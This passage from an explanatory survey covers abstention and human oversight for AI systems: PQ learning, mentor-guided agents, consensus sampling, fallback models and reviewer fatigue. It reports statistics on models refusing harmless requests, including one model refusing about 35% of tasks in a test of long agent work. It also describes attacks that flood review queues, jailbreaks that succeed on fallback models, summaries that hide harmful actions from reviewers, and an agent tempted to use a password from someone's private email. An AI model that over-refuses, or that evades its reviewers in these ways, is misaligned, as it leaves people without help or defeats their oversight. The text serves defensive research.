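The correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with it that often and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so when the rules are simple, it will seldom abstain on other inputs from the same source.

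With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers among the new inputs and the share of needless abstentions on ordinary ones are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For intervals and δ = 5%, this is 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. It holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and who may replace any number of the new inputs with anything. (Tramèr's reduction, by contrast, was about changes of limited size.)

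Leaving the new inputs unrestricted means that learning takes more labelled examples. Without a distribution shift, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can get the error below a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it has. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many labelled examples, instead of about ten.

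The definition leaves out abstentions on inputs from Q, because no absolute limit on them is possible. A classifier trained on Latin letters has no basis for labelling a batch in Georgian script and should abstain on all of it. The limit is relative:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance that also appeared in the bounds for conformal methods. There, a shift reduced the guaranteed success rate. Here it can only add abstentions, which is a much better way to fail. A finer version of the bound protects familiar inputs. If the system abstains on 1% of ordinary inputs, then abstentions on inputs that have become at most three times as common make up at most 3% of the new ones.

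In the handwriting experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simplified version of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs and abstains on those that are clearly new. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors under attack and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. It also worked when half of the new letters were capitals, but so did SelectiveNet, with an error rate of 0.81%. Seeing the whole batch helped much more with the repeated mistake than with letters that were merely unfamiliar.

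### One input at a time

A chatbot can't wait for a batch of inputs before it answers. In the theory of "knows what it knows" learning, by Li, Littman, Walsh and Strehl, inputs can arrive one at a time and in any order. The learner may say "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer, but it must never give a wrong answer. The simplest method keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and gives an answer only when all of those rules agree.

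The assistant may have to say "I don't know" a very large number of times. Suppose a building has 1,000 tenants and at most one has asked the landlord to keep their details private. If callers ask about each tenant in turn and nobody has made such a request, the assistant must say "I don't know" 1,000 times. When the task is to learn an interval on a line, the number of abstentions has no limit. Sayedi and colleagues proposed allowing some mistakes in 2010, and in the building example, allowing one mistake means the assistant never has to abstain. It can share everyone's details and be wrong at most once, but that mistake would reveal the details of the tenant who asked for privacy.

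*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder setting. Natural inputs come from a fixed source, but an attacker can insert any number of others, and the learner never finds out which are which. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions count only on natural inputs. The correct rule must again belong to a known class of VC dimension d, and the learner sees the right label after every round.

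For each input, their learner considers how much uncertainty would remain after either label. If a lot would remain in both cases, it abstains. If one label would remove much of the uncertainty, it predicts the other. A mistake then always teaches the learner a lot, and so there can't be many. When the learner knows the natural source, the total error over T inputs is at most of order d² log T. Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues had a bound of about √T, but only for a few simple classes. (Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected inaccuracies in their proofs and extended the approach to noisy labels, though only for rules that consist of a single threshold.)

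Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, have since improved the bound for a known source. Their learner makes at most

d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. For intervals and a million inputs, that is 96 mistakes, no matter how many of the million come from an attacker who adapts to the learner.

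"Knowing the source" here means being able to compute exactly how likely natural inputs are to have certain properties. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating these quantities naively would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d. They also prove that a learner without this knowledge must make about √T errors for some classes, even at d = 1. In their construction, a million inputs form 1,000 blocks, only one of which is natural. Abstaining on any input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being needless, and answering has at least about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, these errors add up to hundreds over the million inputs.

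*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the source is unknown, with errors of order T^(3/4) over T inputs. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against an attacker who fixes all the inputs in advance. The learner makes about T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) needless abstentions, for any α from 0 up to 1. For a million inputs and d = 1, ignoring constants, this could mean 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions. Almost the same trade-off holds if the learner sees no label after abstaining.

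The results for an unknown source and an attacker who adapts cover only classes of rules with extra structure. For linear rules on p numbers, the bound includes a term of order p⁵, which is about 10¹⁵ for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. That is far more than the number of inputs any assistant will receive.

### Asking a mentor

Ninety-six mistakes in a million may be acceptable for sorting letters, but a single mistake could be too many for an agent that can delete a company's records. A learner can't avoid this risk without help. If two untried actions look alike, but one leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, the learner can only tell them apart by trying one.

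*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It defers to the mentor when that worst-case reward is zero or when, in a randomly drawn model, the mentor would do sufficiently better.

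In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. With E as such an event, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The constant c compares this with its initial probability for an imagined world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. No observation can tell the two worlds apart before E has happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the imagined world seriously and leaves E alone unless the mentor brings it about.

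Nobody has to define E or know that it is dangerous, which is what one would want for situations that safety training missed. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c is 10%, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.995%. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start would raise w. The agent also can't try harmless new things until the mentor has tried them. Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly requests for help decline, and the agent needs far too much computation to build unless its models of the world are very simple.

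*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates, but it begins with a negative result. In the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about an ever smaller share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The inputs may fall into a great many small regions, each with its own right action, so asking about one region teaches the agent nothing about the others.

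The positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable rule and that advice carries over between similar inputs. If x and x′ are a distance s apart, using the mentor's action for x′ on input x may add at most L · s to the chance of catastrophe, for some constant L. The agent mostly follows a rule learned from past answers. It occasionally asks for help at random, and always asks when the action it is about to take has no precedent among nearby inputs.

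Over T inputs, each described by n numbers, the agent asks for help about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times, and its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers per input (n) | Share of inputs on which the agent asks | Factor in the bound on added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
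| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.99 |

If each input is described by ten numbers, the agent would need to see 10⁴² inputs before the share it asks about fell to 10%. With 1,000 numbers, which is modest for a text embedding, the agent asks about nearly every input, and the bound on its risk is still too loose to be useful. These are worst-case bounds, and real inputs may vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings allow.

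The agent in this result aims only to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both still fall to zero, though again more slowly when each input has more numbers.

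### Abstaining when models disagree

Consensus sampling needs no mentor and no similarity between inputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. A random model drafts a response, and the system releases it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

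If the system releases none of R drafts, it abstains. Suppose three models respond to the caller who wants the former tenant's address, and s is 2:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to pass on a message | 70% | 60% | 5% | 72% |
| Asks who is calling | 29% | 39% | 5% | 70% |
| Gives the address | 1% | 1% | 90% | 3% |

Picking a model at random would reveal the address 31% of the time. With five drafts, consensus sampling reveals it 1.9% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. By the theorem, the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, a bound of 5% in this example. The theorem holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe".

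The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how much the models' probabilities overlap (0.505 in the example). Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because a long answer can be worded in many ways. The system would then almost always abstain. Overlap should be larger for short decisions such as "answer", "refuse" or "ask the landlord".

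The method works better against hidden sabotage than against jailbreaks. Someone who plants a secret trigger in one model has to plant the same trigger in several others to get past it, but some jailbreaks work on many models. Reward-model ensembles have the same problem with shared errors. If all three models would give out the address, so would the system. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models sharply weakens the method, and proposes excluding models that seem unsafe for the task. The theorem already allows for such an attacker, so the risk is still at most R times that of the safe models, but that may still be too high.

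### Do language models meet the assumptions?

PQ learning and the sequential methods assume that the correct rule belongs to a known, simple class. If the class is large enough to plausibly contain the right rule for releasing replies, the bounds guarantee nothing. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with their size. With a VC dimension of one billion, Rejectron's error bound stays above 100% until there are about 74 billion labelled examples. A linear rule on 50 features of each request would lower the bound to 4.6% with a million examples, but probably no such rule separates the address from the code for the bicycle shed in every case.

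When the class doesn't contain the right rule, the guarantee has a floor. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that both the error rate on new inputs and the abstention rate on ordinary ones are below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that is 5%. (Random labelling mistakes are less of a problem, because extra examples can average them out.)

Even without its guarantee, Rejectron improves on an ordinary ensemble, whose members may all share an error, by searching for a rule that fits the same examples but rejects the reply. In a rich class of rules, the search will nearly always find one, for good replies as well as bad, so the developer still has to decide which rejections to take seriously.

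The sequential methods also require the correct label after every answer. This condition is met in one of Blanchard and colleagues' motivating examples, where a computer processor predicts which branch of a program comes next and the result is soon available. The landlord's assistant gets no such feedback on whether it should have given a caller an address.

None of the proofs requires a mentor who is always right. They show that the agent does about as well as its mentor, so if the mentor would give out the address, the agent may well do the same. A mentor who has to answer hundreds of thousands of questions is also unlikely to stay careful.

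The need for batches is the easiest condition to meet, because a developer can review conversations after the fact. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an image filter that checks each day's uploads and flags the doubtful ones for inspection. A developer could train a classifier to distinguish last week's conversations from the safety examples and the traffic already reviewed, and have people read the conversations that stand out. A jailbreak that hundreds of users copied would show up as a dense cluster, even if each conversation looked harmless. A new kind of honest request, such as tenants writing in Swahili, would show up the same way.

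Such a review comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it is weakest against rare failures. With ε at 1%, Rejectron's guarantee allows up to 1,000 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000 conversations. If one caller a week asked for a former tenant's address, those requests would never form a cluster.

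## What should happen after a model abstains?

After a system abstains, it can refuse the request, ask a question, give a limited answer, pass the request to a more cautious model, have a stronger model judge the draft, or ask a person. Any of these can do harm, especially when an agent has already started a task.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose a landlord's AI agent is replacing a building's heating controller in January. It has shut down the old controller, and the new one requires a password. The agent can see the password in the caretaker's private email, and an uncertainty signal flags its next step.

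| Response | When it is safe | With the heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Doing nothing harms nobody | The tenants get cold |
| Ask a question | Somebody answers in time, and nothing gets worse meanwhile | Fine if the caretaker picks up the phone |
| Limited answer | The remaining part is harmless and useful by itself | The agent restarts the old controller and stops there |
| More cautious model | It behaves better on this input and can finish the job | It may not know that the heating is off |
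| Stronger judge | It makes different mistakes and sees the facts, not just the agent's account of them | It is quick, but may also see no harm in borrowing a password |
| Person | They have the time, knowledge and authority to decide | The landlord may approve without reading |

Restarting the old controller is probably best, but this is possible only because the agent's last step was reversible. An agent should therefore look for steps it is unsure about before it starts, while refusing still does little harm. Even a chatbot can do harm by refusing. A parent who asks at night about an accidental double dose of medicine needs at least the number of a poison helpline.

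Some platforms let a person do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action, or hand back control so the user can change the action or add information. The landlord could then type in a password.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous and not covered by safety training. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless inputs. It therefore flags 950 dangerous inputs and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its 50,900 alarms are real.

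If a review takes five minutes, one person can do 96 in an eight-hour day. With the detection rate fixed at 95%, the number of reviewers depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Inputs flagged per day | Share that are dangerous | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,900 | 1.9% | 530 |
| 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 114 |
| 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,050 | 90% | 11 |

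Human review starts to look practical at a false-alarm rate of around 0.1%, where about half of the flagged inputs are dangerous. That rate is hard for a detector to reach. If the scores of harmless and dangerous inputs follow bell curves of the same width, catching 95% of dangerous inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires the averages to be 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a rate of 0.1% requires 4.7. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the internal-signal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed most jailbreaks.

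A second automatic check could handle much of the review. If it cleared 98% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, people would receive 1,854 cases a day, 46% of them real. The two checks together would miss 145 of the 1,000 dangerous inputs. But these figures assume that the second check is as accurate on inputs the first one got wrong as on any others.

### When is a review worth its cost?

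Let p be the probability that a response is unacceptable, E the cost of giving an unacceptable response, A the cost of abstaining and R the cost of a review. Reviewers miss a share m of the unacceptable responses they see. The expected costs are then:

- **Answer:** pE
- **Abstain:** A
- **Review:** R + pmE

Without reviewers, the system should abstain when p is above A/E, which is Chow's rule again. With reviewers, a review is cheaper than answering when

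p > R / ((1 − m)E),

and cheaper than abstaining when

p < (A − R) / (mE).

Suppose E is 1,000, A is 20, R is 5 and reviewers miss 20% of bad responses. The system should answer when p is below about 0.6%, ask for a review between 0.6% and 7.5%, and abstain above that. The worst cases don't go to a person because too many would slip through. (This simple version assumes that reviewers never block a good response and that abstaining always costs the same.)

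The two conditions can both hold only if R < (1 − m)A. In the example, reviews stop being worthwhile once reviewers miss 75% of bad responses. An input flagged by the detector above has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. At that miss rate, the expected loss would be 19.0 for reviewing it, 20 for refusing it and 18.7 for answering it, so answering despite the flag would have the lowest expected loss.

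The loss from abstaining, A, can also change in the middle of a task. When the heating is off, A might be 500 instead of 20. If reviewers miss only 20% of bad responses, a review then has a lower expected loss than abstaining at every value of p.

### Fallback models

If a weaker model can give a reasonable answer instead, abstaining does little harm. With A at 2 and everything else as before, a review is never worthwhile, and the system should switch to the weaker model whenever p exceeds 0.2%. This helps explain why a developer might accept many false alarms.

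When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for an older model to answer requests that its classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or flagged as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users are told when this happens. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In biology, they initially flagged almost every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from August, describes an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%. The classifiers still flag some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had chosen a wider margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks.

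These classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, not for gaps in safety training. A less capable model is a sensible fallback if the danger comes from the stronger model's capabilities, but a poor one if it comes from bad judgement, since an older model may have the same gap or a larger one. The landlord's assistant would be safer with a fallback that cannot open the tenants' files. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, points out that every successful attack in one set of tests in the Fable 5.1 system card ran on the fallback model. Switching models did not stop those attacks, though the attackers may have gained less from the weaker model.

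Switching models can also disrupt a long task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agent work, and that another model took over partway through. Anthropic's help page now describes a setting that pauses the conversation instead, so users can edit the message or choose another model.

Another approach is to check the user as well as the request. Answering a question about a software flaw may be fine if a defender asks it and dangerous if a thief does, and no classifier can tell the two users apart if their words are the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model, one for everybody, with strong safeguards, and one for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI also offers vetted users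 a cybersecurity model trained to refuse less, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

How often a model refuses depends heavily on the requests. *HealMed* (2026) put ordinary medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly because it refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

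Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reports that current models refuse few prompts from the classic collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. They answer requests for harsh opinions much less often. Jordan asked nine models which institution of a given kind best fits an accusation, in their opinion. Claude Opus 5 gave a full answer 29.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.8%. Some caution is reasonable, since the answer accuses a real institution. Jordan also kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, so the results don't represent all questions of this type. Counting only a model's own refusals also misses requests that the provider's classifier blocks, which Jordan logged separately.

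Developers now compete on low rates of false refusal, but *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology research prompts, notes that no shared evidence supports their claims in scientific fields. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.1 also scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, than the identical model with fewer safeguards, a gap that paddo attributes to cyber safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

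### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger model can serve as the second check. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the comparisons used in training. Its reward model takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which response is better. Because both responses answer the same prompt, it doesn't matter that reward scores have no common zero.

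The uncertainty of a comparison is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is an embedding of the prompt and both responses, Σ measures how much the training comparisons leave undetermined, and λ sets the scale. This is close to the Bayesian last layer described earlier. It is near 1 for familiar pairs and grows with distance from the training data. It leaves out doubt about pairs that are simply too close to call, because a better judge can't do much about those.

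When u exceeded a threshold, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random. On RewardBench, the percentage of correct verdicts was:

| Pairs sent to the judge | All pairs, by uncertainty | All pairs, at random | Safety pairs, by uncertainty | Safety pairs, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
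| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

Routing by uncertainty achieved most of the improvement the judge could provide, with 42.5% of the calls. On RM-Bench, a harder test, sending 44% of the pairs to the judge this way raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate for the same running time. In 540 seconds on RewardBench, it reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random routing.

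The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these verdicts and measured how often its answers won on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. Sending the judge a random 6% of pairs lowered the rate to 26.5%, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise.

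In the safety columns, which are the most relevant here, random routing did better than routing by uncertainty at the two larger budgets. Random routing reached 91.6%, above both the reward model and the judge, which is possible only if the two make some different mistakes. So the judge could correct some of the reward model's safety errors, but routing by uncertainty didn't send it the right pairs, probably because the reward model was confident about them. The gap is only a dozen or so pairs, and uncertainty did slightly better than chance on RM-Bench's safety questions, so this result may be noise. Still, it is what we would expect if reward models are confidently wrong about inputs that their training didn't cover.

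The judge also makes mistakes. By itself it got 8.9% of the safety pairs wrong, compared with 10.6% for the much smaller reward model, and errors tend to be correlated even between models from different companies. A judge can also be least reliable on the hardest cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a judge that gives the probability that a mathematical answer is correct, and adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers. The adjusted probabilities were fairly accurate overall, but on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28%, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

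### Handing cases to people

A model that will work alongside people needs to rank its answers well, so that it keeps those most likely to be right and hands over the others. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained models directly for this. The model states its confidence with every answer, and the algorithm ranks a batch of N answers from least to most confident. The answer with rank r earns +α if it is right and −α if it is wrong, where

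α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

In a batch of four, the weights α are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A mistake in the most confident answer counts about eight times as much as one in the least confident, because the most confident answer is given at every threshold, while the least confident is given only if the system answers everything.

The most confident 10% of answers were right 66.0% of the time on the type of question used in training, compared with 45.5% after training on correctness alone. On other tasks, the figures were 62.0% and 52.6%, so some of the benefit carried over.

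Luo and colleagues then simulated a medical deployment. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 57% to 59% of examination questions right, and they looked for a confidence threshold that would raise accuracy to 75% on the questions it answered. With that threshold, the model answered 38 of 1,273 new questions (3.0%) and got 30 of them right (78.9%), leaving 1,235 for people. The threshold was already 100% stated confidence, so it could not have been raised to meet a stricter target. A stronger model would surely answer more. The method also needs answers that a program can check, and the experiment did not include people to answer the remaining questions.

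People do not always catch errors in the work they check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm supervise an agent that uses a web browser. Even with a person checking, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result. On one task, calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts did. One participant read in a log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed two.

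The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. These studies are small, and the participants checked whole tasks, whereas single flagged actions may be easier to check.

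### Tired reviewers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when reviewers tire. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them hard to judge, each with a risk score from a language model. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting the reviewer unnecessarily. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, escalating almost everything gives the lowest penalty.

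Turan then assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C cases, loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further case, and never falls below 20%. With C at 25, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the guard escalated 64% of all actions. It was 57% when the guard escalated everything. This optimum follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agents.

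The *Singapore Consensus* quotes Perplexity and Anthropic warning of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without looking. Microsoft recommends escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that approval fatigue can weaken oversight long before any visible failure.

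*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting the decay by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The same count gives an estimate of m, the miss rate that determines whether reviews are worthwhile. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval.

### Flooding the queue

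An attacker can deliberately tire reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, a guard that escalated 88% of the harmless actions quickly used up the reviewer's attention, and with 50 harmless actions the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that escalated only 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. The simulation apparently assumes that the more lenient guard still flags the malicious action, which a skilled attacker would try to prevent.

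The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to cause approval fatigue in reviewers or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Reviewers should therefore see the action itself.

Deterring needless escalations also helps. According to its help page, Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model responds. A landlord could limit how many escalated requests each caller can have waiting, although an attacker with a hundred phone numbers would get around that.

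The developer must also decide what happens when the queue is full. If the system starts answering doubtful requests without review, the attacker only has to fill the queue and then ask for the former tenant's address. If it refuses them all, the address is safe, but a tenant with an unusual and urgent problem gets no help while the attacker keeps calling.
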